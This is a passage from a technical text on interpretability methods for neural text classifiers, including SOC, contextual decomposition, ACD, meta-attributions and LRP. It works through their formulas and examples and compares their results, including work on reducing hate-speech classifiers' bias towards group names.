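A context-free score is well suited to testing whether a classifier over-reacts to a word, because that depends on the classifier's behaviour across many sentences. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied SOC to this problem in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. A BERT classifier had flagged as hate speech a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred of "black against black". The researchers suspected that such models react to group names and neglect the surrounding words.

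They trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The Gab training set had 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them labelled as hate. They chose 25 words that name groups, including "muslim", "gay" and "women", from the most heavily weighted words in a linear classifier. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none contained hate speech except possibly in quotations. The BERT model trained on Gab flagged 22% of the articles as hate. When the researchers averaged SOC scores over the Gab test posts, "jews", "muslim", "islam" and "mexican" were among the twenty words that pushed predictions most strongly towards "hate".

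Deleting the group names from all the texts is the simplest remedy, but it also deletes information that the classifier needs. Kennedy and colleagues changed the training objective instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap G} [\phi(w)]^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary classification loss, $G$ is the list of group names, $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the score of each group name towards zero.

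The choice of $\phi$ matters in a sentence like "I hate women". Without its last word this is no longer hate speech, so a good classifier has to react to "women" here. A penalty on the word's occlusion score would discourage that correct reaction. A penalty on a context-free score should do less damage, because it targets the word's average effect and leaves the classifier free to learn the combination. The researchers tested both penalties, with ten runs of each BERT variant:

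| Training method | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles | F1 on Stormfront | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

The models trained on Stormfront faced only 5,000 articles, which contained ten of the group names.

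Three of the methods reached about 90% on the news articles after training on Gab, so they are easy to compare. The SOC penalty had an F1 of 66.7 on hate speech, against 64.1 for the occlusion penalty and 63.4 for deletion. This advantage is modest, since the standard deviation between runs was about three points. The occlusion penalty fell behind because its precision dropped from 69.9% to 60.6%. Its recall was the highest of all at 69.7%, which is surprising because a penalty that discouraged correct reactions to group names should have made the model miss more hate speech.

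The SOC scores changed as intended. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in the ranking and "islam" by 882, while "traitor", "poisoned" and "infection" moved into the top twenty. So did "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which have no obvious connection with hate speech. The fall of the group names is weak evidence because training had penalised the same score used for the ranking, so the news articles are the better test.

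The scores used in training were also only roughly context independent. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues used five sampled contexts and a five-word window, compared with twenty contexts and a twenty-word window for analysis. One training pass through the Gab data still took almost 20 minutes, compared with 5 for plain BERT and under 13 with the occlusion penalty.

In an independent replication with mixed results, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reused most of the original code on different hardware and got lower F1 scores on Gab than the original paper. The SOC penalty with α = 0.1 again had the best F1, at 64.2 against 60.1 for plain BERT, but accuracy on the news articles rose only from 70.5% to 74.6%. They count the original improvements on Stormfront as reproduced, although in their own results accuracy on the news articles fell from 91.9% to 90.9%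 with the SOC penalty. They count the claim that SOC has better recall than deletion as not reproduced, although their recall on Gab was 66.2% for SOC and 56.0% for deletion. On a new set of Twitter posts, both penalties raised F1 well above plain BERT's 51.6, to 69.1 with occlusion and 66.4 with SOC.

Together, the two papers give reasonable support for penalising the scores of group names, but much less for the claim that those scores need to be context independent.

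In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) argue that this problem needs more than one score per word. They define a word's necessity as the probability that replacing it changes the prediction, and its sufficiency as the probability that inserting it into similar texts that lack it produces the prediction. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not hateful. Each score relates to a different error. If group names are sufficient for a classifier to predict hate speech, it will flag harmless sentences such as "we are a group of women". If they are unnecessary, it will flag abuse of things that are not protected groups, such as a complaint about cauliflower. Occlusion roughly measures necessity, and an average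 over many contexts is closer to sufficiency, which may be why the averaged score seemed better to penalise.

Balkır and colleagues' work also shows a difficulty with averaging over contexts. They use a language model to rewrite the words around the one they are studying. If that model were also trained on hateful posts, a group name could cause it to generate hateful text, and even a good classifier would then predict "hate". The group name would appear sufficient for that prediction because of the text generated around it. To prevent this, they trained the language model only on posts labelled neutral. The same problem could affect SOC scores for group names whenever the sampling model is trained on a corpus like Gab, since a phrase's single score still depends on which sentences go into the average.

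Penalising a fixed list of words also leaves combinations of words untouched. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (2021), Yao, Chen and colleagues, including Jin, show people a coloured map of a model's word scores and ask them to describe in English what is wrong. For example, a sentiment model had called "they prove more distressing than attractive" positive, so a person might advise raising the score of "distressing" when it comes before "than" and a positive word. A parser turns the advice into a logical rule, and a matching program applies the rule to similar sentences, such as one containing "more depressing than entertaining". Training then adjusts the scores of single words and the interactions between them. Yao and colleagues report better performance on the new type of text for three pairs of datasets, and less bias against group names.

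### Measuring context dependence

Jin and colleagues remove context dependence by averaging a phrase's score over different contexts. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) keeps the context-dependent score and calculates how much of it comes from each of the other words.

Their method works with any word-scoring method that can run on a partly masked sentence. Choose a word $i$ in a sentence of $d$ words. For every set $S$ of other words, let $\phi_i(S \cup \{i\})$ be the score that word $i$ gets when only $i$ and the words in $S$ are present. This defines a game in which the other words are the players and the winnings are the score of word $i$. The meta-attribution of word $j$ to word $i$ is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game:

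$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}} \left[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\right].$$

Here $[d]$ is the set of all words. The word's own part, $\varphi_{i \to i}$, is its score when everything else is masked. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this part and the contributions of all the other words add up exactly to the original score.

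For "not interesting", the sum has a single term. If occlusion is the underlying method, "interesting" gets +2.0 with "not" masked and −1.2 with "not" present, so the meta-attribution of "not" to "interesting" is −3.2. The occlusion scores break down as follows:

| Word | Own part | Due to the other word | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| interesting | +2.0 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| not | −0.4 | −3.2 | −3.6 |

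Both rows include the full interaction of −3.2, and this double counting reverses the sign of occlusion's surplus. If the underlying method is Shapley values, each word's score includes only half of the interaction. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values, the two directions always add up to the Shapley Taylor index for the pair, one of the interaction scores that Tsang and colleagues had compared with SOC.

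The own part is the score with $S$ empty, which the argument from the surplus called for. A user can therefore see both scores for "interesting", +2.0 alone and −1.2 in this sentence, and why they differ. This would also help with "unpredictable steering", where "unpredictable" would keep its −1.8 and the noun's effect would appear as a separate amount.

With other underlying methods, the influence between two words can differ by direction. Baniecki and colleagues applied theirs to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, using a method that traces the output back through the network. In a prompt about a chest scan, "pulmonary" mattered more when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" would have mattered more without "pulmonary". They describe the language-model experiments as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

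Their figures for image generation bear more directly on averaging. ConceptAttention maps the part of a picture that corresponds to a word such as "dog", but the map depends on which other words the user lists. Baniecki and colleagues replaced each word's map with its Shapley value over subsets of the listed words, which averages over contexts much as Jin and colleagues do. On a standard set of labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 61% to 80% when several words were listed. Here averaging made the answers more accurate as well as more stable. The labels made it possible to check accuracy, but nobody can directly check the score of a phrase in this way.

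## Contextual decomposition and why its scores depend on context

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition (CD) to give a word like "interesting" a score free of the influence of "not". CD removes no words from the sentence. For each phrase, it runs the LSTM once on the whole text and splits every hidden value in two. For the state and the cell,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c.$$

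Here $\beta$ is the phrase's own part. The remainder $\gamma$ contains whatever the other words contribute, either by themselves or in combination with the phrase. All the parts start at zero, and a rule for each operation in the network carries them forward to the last word. The phrase score is then

$$\phi(p, x) = W_l \beta_T.$$

The class scores are $W_l\beta_T + W_l\gamma_T$, so Murdoch and colleagues interpret the phrase score as the amount the phrase adds to the class score, like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

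### How CD splits each operation

In the earlier example, "interesting" adds 0.72 to an entry of the LSTM's memory by itself but only 0.08 after "not", because "not" lowers the input gate from 0.9 to 0.1. We take the phrase to be the single word "interesting".

In a linear layer, the network multiplies vectors by a matrix and adds a bias. CD multiplies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by the matrix separately, adding the products for words inside the phrase to $\beta$ and those for words outside it to $\gamma$. The learned bias belongs to no word, so CD keeps it as a third part, which Jin and colleagues write as $\zeta$. In the example, suppose "interesting" adds $\beta = 2.2$ to the gate's input, "not" adds $\gamma = -4.4$ through the previous state, and the bias is zero.

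The gate now applies the logistic function to the sum, which is −2.2, and gets 0.10. A non-linear function of a sum has no obvious division among the terms of the sum. CD takes the change that the phrase makes when the other words are present and the change it makes when they are absent, and averages the two:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+\zeta) - \sigma(\gamma+\zeta)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\sigma(\beta+\zeta) - \sigma(\zeta)].$$

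Adding "interesting" raises the gate from 0.01 to 0.10 when "not" is present and from 0.50 to 0.90 when "not" is absent, an average increase of about 0.24. The same calculation gives −0.64 for "not". The remaining 0.50 is $\sigma(\zeta)$, the gate's value when no word influences it. The three parts add up to 0.10.

This rule is a Shapley value with two players, the phrase and the rest of the sentence, except that the bias always comes first. Murdoch and colleagues report that putting the bias first improved their results. A gate can have four terms in their version because they treat the current word and the phrase's earlier words separately, while Jin and colleagues merge the two into $\beta$.

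Next, the LSTM multiplies the gate by the candidate content. If one factor is $\beta^a + \gamma^a + \zeta^a$ and the other is $\beta^b + \gamma^b + \zeta^b$, their product has nine terms. CD counts three of them as the phrase's own:

$$\beta = \beta^a \odot \beta^b + \beta^a \odot \zeta^b + \zeta^a \odot \beta^b.$$

Every term with a $\gamma$ in it goes to the remainder, and so does the product of the two biases. If the candidate content of 0.8 comes entirely from "interesting", three terms are left:

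| Part of the gate | Times the candidate content | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| "interesting", 0.24 | +0.20 | $\beta$ |
| bias, 0.50 | +0.40 | $\beta$ |
| "not", −0.64 | −0.52 | $\gamma$ |

CD therefore assigns +0.60 to "interesting", although the network adds only 0.08 to its memory. The phrase "not" gets nothing from this product, because the content comes from a word outside the phrase. The phrase "not interesting" gets the full 0.08, because it contains both words. The surplus in this entry is 0.08 − 0.60 − 0 = −0.52, which is the interaction that CD leaves out of both words' individual scores. CD thus finds a strong negative interaction where occlusion would find a positive one.

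The same rule applies to the product of the forget gate and the old memory, so a phrase's score can shrink as more words follow it, even if the network forgets very little of the phrase. Suppose a later word sets the forget gate to 0.9, of which 0.5 is due to the bias and 0.4 to the later word. The network keeps 90% of the phrase's content in memory, but $\beta$ keeps only 50%, because the other 40% involves a word outside the phrase and moves to $\gamma$. After three such words, the network still has 73% of the phrase's content, while $\beta$ has 12.5%.

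CD splits $\tanh(c_t)$ with the averaged rule and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate $o_t$. Murdoch and colleagues say that the output gate could be split like the forget gate, but that this did not improve their results.

### How the context gets in

By itself, "interesting" would have added 0.72 to the memory, but its CD score is 0.60. The 0.12 difference is about a fifth of the true interaction of −0.64, so the word's score still contains some of the influence of "not".

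As Jin and colleagues point out, a phrase's score depends on context because the first bracket of the averaged rule contains $\gamma$, which depends on the sentence. A network with one tanh unit and no bias is enough to show this. In this example, the phrase adds 1 to the unit's input in every sentence, and the other words add 0, 2 or −2.

| Input from the other words, $\gamma$ | Change if the phrase is removed | CD score |
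|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.396 |
| −2 | 0.202 | 0.482 |

For $\gamma = 2$, the calculation is ½(tanh 3 − tanh 2) + ½(tanh 1 − tanh 0) = 0.016 + 0.381 = 0.396. The phrase and its own input are the same in all three rows, but CD gives the phrase three different scores. Context independence requires a phrase to get the same score in any two sentences that contain it, so this example proves that CD is not context independent.

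However, context can change only half of CD's score, because the second bracket contains no $\gamma$. In this example, CD's score stays between 0.381 and 0.843, while the occlusion score can range from almost 0 to 0.924. At a single activation function, CD is therefore exactly half as sensitive to context as occlusion.

Context also affects a phrase's score through the output gate, which contextual decomposition does not divide. Fixing the averaged rule would not remove this effect. The gate depends on the current word and on everything before it. If the phrase's part of $\tanh(c_t)$ is 0.762, a gate of 0.9 turns it into 0.69 and a gate of 0.3 turns it into 0.23.

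The averaged rule also affects the surplus. Suppose a sentence consists of two phrases, which add 1 and 2 to the input of the tanh unit. CD scores the phrases at 0.396 and 0.599 and the whole sentence at tanh 3 = 0.995, which is their sum, so the surplus is zero. If each phrase kept the score it has by itself, the surplus would be 0.995 − 0.762 − 0.964 = −0.731, because the unit is close to its maximum of 1 and the second phrase has little left to add. The averaged rule divides this interaction between the phrases, as Shapley values always do. The same happens however many linear layers and activation functions the network stacks. When two phrases make up the whole sentence, CD can find an interaction between them only where the network multiplies values together. An LSTM does this at every word, which helps explain why CD could find negation in LSTMs.

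### The original evidence for CD

In Murdoch and colleagues' own tests, CD did well despite the leak. They compared it with leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, a gradient method and cell decomposition. The gradient method multiplies a word's vector by the slope of the output. Cell decomposition, an older method for LSTMs, writes the output as a sum of word scores.

One test compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which people generally trust when the regression is accurate. On SST, the regression classified 83.2% of reviews correctly, four percentage points fewer than the LSTM. Another test used SST reviews containing a phrase that was between one third and two thirds of the review's length and had the opposite sentiment label to the whole review. A good method's scores should separate the positive phrases from the negative ones despite the surrounding text.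 The measure of separation was a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores, which is 1 for perfect separation.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
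| Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

CD ranks first in two columns and second to cell decomposition in the Yelp column. Cell decomposition gets a zero for separation because its distributions were reversed, with negative phrases scoring higher than positive ones. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

The remaining test used short phrases from Yelp reviews. In "used to be my favorite", where the other methods went wrong, CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. To check whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues used a logistic regression on short word sequences to find phrases of up to five words that scored beyond 1.5 in one direction but contained a part that scored strongly in the other. CD's scores for the positive parts and the negative parts had clearly separate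 distributions, while the four other methods gave nearly identical distributions for both.

These results are good evidence that CD removes much of the influence of context, but weaker evidence that its scores describe the LSTM. A dictionary of positive and negative words, made without looking at the network, would probably pass all three tests. The negation experiment is harder to pass with such a dictionary, because a list of single words contains no interactions.

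### ACD's changed rules

Singh and colleagues wanted to compute CD scores for other kinds of network, including the convolutional networks that classify images. These use a simpler activation function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The original CD rules did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) changes two of the rules.

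The first change removes the other words from the activation rule:

$$\beta' = \sigma(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\beta).$$

In the tanh example, the phrase now gets 0.762 in all three contexts. The surplus of the two-phrase sentence becomes −0.731, so the interaction is no longer divided between the phrases.

The other change concerns the bias. ACD does not keep it as a third part but shares it out at once, in proportion to the size of what each side contributes:

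$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.$$

Dividing the bias this way makes the phrase's score depend on the other words. Suppose that the phrase contributes $W\beta = 1$ and the bias is 1. If the other words contribute $W\gamma = 1$, the phrase gets half of the bias and its part is 1.5. If they contribute 3, it gets a quarter of the bias and its part is 1.25. Even in a network with only this layer, ACD gives the phrase different scores in different sentences, so it fails context independence too.

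If every bias were zero, the phrase's part would pass through a stack of linear and ReLU layers exactly as if the rest of the input were zeros. In image networks, context can also affect the scores through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring numbers. Which number is kept depends on the whole image, and ACD passes on the phrase's part of that number.

Singh and colleagues base their case for the new rules on heat maps of individual photographs. In these maps, sharing out the bias reduces the noise, and the new ReLU rule stops scores from becoming unrealistically large in regions that should not matter. The maps look most sensible with both changes. On their smaller models, including the LSTM for film reviews, they found that the changes had no large effect.

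### Whether context dependence explains poor scores

On the LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained on SST-2, the correlation with a linear model's word coefficients was 0.62 for CD and 0.25 for ACD. Jin and colleagues attribute the uneven quality of CD and ACD explanations across models to context dependence. If that were the main cause, ACD should do better than CD on an LSTM, because ACD's activation rule ignores the other words and only its bias rule depends on them. Something other than context dependence must be lowering ACD's scores.

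A likely candidate is the activation function. ReLU and tanh map zero to zero, so a phrase that contributes nothing to a unit gets no credit for it. The logistic function maps zero to 0.5, so if $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ is applied to an LSTM's gates, a phrase with no influence on a gate is still assigned a contribution of 0.5, which the next multiplication carries into the memory. The original rule avoids this problem by subtracting $\sigma(\zeta)$.

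Singh and colleagues gave the new activation rule for ReLU only. A later book chapter, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), refers readers to the original CD rules for the logistic function and tanh. Jin and colleagues describe the new rule as ACD's treatment of activation functions in general. If they applied it to the gates of their LSTMs, they were testing it on a kind of network it wasn't meant for. This would explain why they found a large difference between CD and ACD when Singh and colleagues found little. It also fits the results for BERT, whose activation function is close to ReLU. ACD did slightly better than CD there, though both did badly.

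Removing context also has a drawback. In the tanh example with $\gamma = 2$, the unit's value is 0.995 with the phrase and 0.964 without it, yet ACD assigns the phrase 0.762. That leaves 0.233 for the other words, although they would produce 0.964 by themselves. This split measures what the phrase could do to a unit with no other input, and every later layer then works with parts that may be far from any values that occurred in the network. A more context-independent rule therefore need not describe the model more accurately, and CD's average is a compromise between ACD's rule and occlusion.

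### Choosing which interactions count

Murdoch and colleagues chose which cross-terms CD counts as the phrase's own when it decomposes a product, and they could have chosen others. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, presented a generalised contextual decomposition that lets the user decide which kinds of cross-term go into $\beta$.

Jumelet and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer that another group had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb must be plural because "boys" is plural. The network has to keep this information in memory while it processes "near the car", and those words help set the gates that keep it there. The original CD rule assigns every product involving those words to the remainder, so part of the credit for "boys" is lost before the network reaches the verb.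 They therefore count a product as part of the phrase's contribution if the content comes from the phrase and only the gate's value comes from other words, but not if the phrase sets the gate and other words supply the content.

This makes the score depend more on context, whereas Jin and colleagues wanted it to depend less. Jumelet and colleagues instead ask where a particular prediction came from, and the words that kept "boys" in memory are part of the answer.

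Jumelet and colleagues also disagree with Murdoch and colleagues about the bias. If a tanh unit receives 1 from the bias and 1 from the phrase, putting the bias first gives it 0.762 and leaves 0.202 for the phrase. Averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.482. Jumelet and colleagues consider the averaged division fairer, and use all orders for the bias as well as for the other terms. This choice can have a large effect. In one test, they kept only the subject's contribution, without any interaction with the biases, and checked whether it favoured the correct verb in simple sentences with a singular subject. It did in 7.7% of cases with the bias first and in 69.7% with all orders. Their general conclusions were the same either way.

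Using all orders, they then looked at sentences with a second noun between subject and verb:

| Subject | Noun in between | Full model correct | Subject's contribution only | Gate biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| singular | plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| plural | singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| plural | plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb, so singular is the model's default and a plural verb needs evidence from the subject. This is the default even though the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common as the singular ones in the training text. Similarly, the gate biases alone favoured "he" over "she" in every test sentence, including those in which both people were women.

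This affects phrase scores because it shows that a bias can encode something the model has learned. ACD's bias rule would give a phrase a share of the singular default, even though that default exists before the model processes any words. CD has a milder form of this problem because it counts the product of a bias and the phrase's content as part of the phrase's contribution.

### Parts that add up can still be wrong

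Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, checked how closely CD's two parts add up to the network's output. The average error at the class scores was below one part in 100,000. The rules make the parts add up by construction, so the check confirms the arithmetic. As Saphra and Lopez note, it does not detect errors in how CD divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words. Changing the words outside the phrase may still change the phrase's part.

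They call this error crucial because they use CD to measure those interactions. Their measure is a surplus computed on vectors. For two sets of words $A$ and $B$,

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert},$$

where $h_A$ is the phrase part of the LSTM's state when $A$ is the phrase. If the measure is zero, the two contributions simply add up. In an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text, it was generally lower for words further apart in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs with the same number of words between them. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ already contain some of the interaction, as the leak in CD implies, the measure will tend to come out too small. A leak of similar size everywhere would leave the trend intact, but the size of any single value is uncertain.

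A second experiment depends more heavily on the split. Saphra and Lopez made up a language of random symbols with one rule, that an opening symbol is always followed by a closing symbol a fixed number of places later, as "either" is followed by "or". They trained some LSTMs on text where the sequences between the two symbols were also common elsewhere. On new sequences these models failed to predict the closing symbol, so they appeared not to have learned the rule. Under CD, however, the opening symbol's own part favoured the closing symbol, and it did so earlier in training than in models that had seen only unfamiliar sequences. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the first group learned the rule but tied it closely to the familiar sequences.

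That may well be true, but no behaviour of the full model confirms it. The conclusion relies on the opening symbol's part being a fair measure of what the symbol does by itself, which the adding-up check cannot test.

### Contextual decomposition in transformers

Transformers such as BERT need a rule for attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It matches queries with keys to get its weights, and the vectors it averages are the values. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split queries, keys and values with ACD's linear rule, including its shared bias, and then let the phrase's parts interact only with each other:

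$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{match}} &= \beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\,\beta_{\text{query}} / \sqrt{d_k} \\
\beta_{\text{weight}} &= \operatorname{softmax}(\beta_{\text{match}}) \\
\beta_{\text{out}} &= \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of a key. At each step, $\gamma$ is whatever remains of the real value.

If used to score phrases, this would fail context independence because of the bias, as ACD does, and also because of the softmax. In the first layer, words outside the phrase have a phrase part of zero, so their match is zero. But softmax turns this into $e^0 = 1$ before dividing by the total, so these words still take up attention. Suppose the phrase is one word, which matches itself with a score of 2. In a sentence of four words, its attention to itself is $e^2 / (e^2 + 3) = 0.71$. In a sentence of twenty words, it is $e^2 /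 (e^2 + 19) = 0.28$. The phrase's part shrinks as the sentence grows, whatever the other words are.

Hsu and colleagues instead used the method to find circuits, the small sets of components inside a language model that carry out a particular task. Here $\beta$ starts at a component inside the network and is often the difference between that component's current activity and its average activity. The method then computes how much of that difference reaches other components and the output. They tested it on three standard tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Its average score for recovering the attention heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand was 97%, where 100% would mean ranking all of those heads above every other head. It took seconds, while an established method that switches components off one at a time often took hours.

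These results show that the decomposition can trace influence through a transformer quickly and well enough to rank components, but they do not test the scores of words or phrases. Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation, which is true in the sense that the parts always add up to the whole.

### Where backward propagation departs from leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the same quantities in the other direction, starting with the class score and passing it back through the layers. At each operation, it divides the score among the inputs so that the total stays the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines why LRP's results differ from the effect of leaving a word out.

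One cause is the rule for products. AttnLRP, a recent version of the method, splits the credit for each multiplication equally between its two factors. If the network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two factors get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. You et al. confirmed the effect in small attention networks that recognised handwritten digits and differed only in how they grouped their multiplications.

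CD's product rule passes this test. If only one of the three numbers belongs to the phrase, every product multiplies it by a number from outside the phrase, so the phrase's score is zero under both groupings. The averaged activation rule has a similar weakness, though. Applying ReLU twice gives the same output as applying it once, but with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the averaged rule gives the phrase 0.5 after one ReLU and 0.25 after two. ACD's rule gives 1 both times. So even for a fixed sentence, CD's score depends on the network's sequence of operations as well as on the function it computes.

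The other cause You et al. identify is softmax. When a word matches all positions equally, softmax still spreads attention evenly among them, and AttnLRP passes credit back along these weights as though they were evidence. CP-LRP, an older version, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends credit only through the values. In BERT models for film reviews, CP-LRP's word scores correlated better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP's did. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did better on tests that add or delete words in order of their scores.

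Matching leave-one-out is also a doubtful goal for a method that scores a tree of phrases, because a perfect match would again give "interesting" a negative score when it follows "not".

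## Averaging scores over sampled contexts with SOC and SCD

CD's score for a phrase changes from sentence to sentence because its activation rule contains $\gamma$, the part due to the other words. Jin and colleagues repeatedly replace those words with other plausible ones and average the results, so that no single context has much influence. This averaging turns input occlusion into Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) and CD into Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD).

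### N-context independent importance

Both methods estimate the same kind of quantity, which Jin and colleagues call N-context independent importance:

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\,[\,s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\,].$$

The window $\delta$ is the run of $N$ words next to the phrase. Erasing it from the sentence leaves $x_{-\delta}$, which contains the phrase and any words further away. The replacement words $\hat{x}_\delta$ come from the probability distribution $P(\hat{x}_\delta \mid x_{-\delta})$, so the phrase and the distant words both affect which replacements are likely. The first term is the class score of the refilled sentence, and the second is the class score of the same sentence with the phrase $p$ masked. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the difference over all possible replacements, weighted by their probability.

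Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the word "very" in "The film is very interesting". With $N = 1$, sampled words replace "is" and "interesting", which might produce "the film seems very long" or "the film was very funny". The score for "very" is the average drop in the class score when the word is removed from each version.

$N$ counts the words on each side of the phrase, although the definition describes $\hat{x}_\delta$ as a sequence of $N$ words, which suggests a total. In the example, $N = 1$ means one word before "very" and one word after it. INK Lab (2020), a research group at the University of Southern California, published code for both methods alongside the paper, and the code fits this reading. It draws the left and right neighbours separately, generates $N + 1$ words in each direction, and keeps as many as the window needs. Jin and colleagues set $N$ to 10 in their experiments,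 so up to twenty words change around each phrase.

If $N$ is large enough for the window to cover the rest of the sentence, only the phrase remains from the original. Jin and colleagues call the score in this limit equivalent to the context-independent importance $\phi^g(p)$ introduced earlier, the average fall in the class score over all sentences that contain $p$, but the two differ slightly. Refilling a window keeps the number of words the same, so the score for "interesting" at the end of a five-word sentence is an average over five-word sentences that end in "interesting". The formula for $\phi^g$ averages over sentences of every length, with the word in every position. The two averages would differ for an LSTM that gives more weight to the last few words.

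### Where the contexts come from

The contexts can come from the training corpus. To score "interesting", one could collect every training sentence that contains it, mask the word in each and average the drops in the class score. Jin and colleagues tested this variant, which they called Statistic. On the SST-2 LSTM, it does about as well as SOC on single words (word ρ of 0.727, compared with 0.723) but worse on phrases (phrase ρ of 0.496, compared with 0.565), where it is only slightly better than plain occlusion (0.490).

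Many long phrases never occur in the training sentences. For these phrases, according to Jin and colleagues, the results of the Statistic variant move towards those of occlusion, presumably because the only known sentence containing the phrase is the one being explained. This is a serious problem for a tree of phrases, because the nodes near the top cover long stretches of text that probably occur nowhere else.

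A language model solves this problem because it can generate neighbours for a phrase it has not seen before. Jin and colleagues trained one for each dataset, on the same texts as the classifier. It is an LSTM of the same size as the LSTM classifier. Its forward half learns to predict the next word and generates the text after the phrase, while its backward half learns to predict the previous word and generates the text before it. Both halves sample each word from the predicted probabilities, so repeated runs give different contexts. For BERT, which splits rare words into pieces, the language model also generates pieces, so a window of ten pieces may cover fewer than ten words.

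Before sampling, the code replaces the window with padding. The forward half then processes the sentence from its first word to the end of the phrase and samples the words that follow. These words can depend on distant words to the left but not to the right, so they may not connect with an ending such as "and I left after an hour". The left and right neighbours are also sampled separately, so they can be inconsistent with each other.

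The sampled text is probably of modest quality. One of INK Lab's scripts loads a language model for SST-2 whose file name includes a validation loss of 11.63. The training program adds the losses of the model's two halves, so the average loss per half is about 5.8 per word. A loss of 5.8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 336 equally likely words.

The backward half also seems to have a bug. It was trained to process text from right to left, but the sampling function feeds it words from left to right. When it starts to generate the left neighbours, it has processed the beginning of the sentence in the wrong order and hasn't processed most of the words after the phrase. Its last input is still the phrase's first word, so the nearest neighbour may fit reasonably well. If Jin and colleagues used the same code in their experiments, the left-hand contexts were less natural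 than their description suggests.

### Sampling and Occlusion

SOC computes the average directly from the classifier's outputs. For each phrase it goes through these steps:

1. Mark a window of up to $N$ words on each side of the phrase.
2. Draw replacement words for the window from the language model.
3. Run the classifier on the refilled sentence and note the class score.
4. Replace the phrase with padding, keep the same replacement words in the window, and run the classifier again.
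5. Subtract the second class score from the first.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $K$ differences, and average them.

With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of $K$ sampled contexts and $0_p$ for the padding that replaces the phrase, the score is

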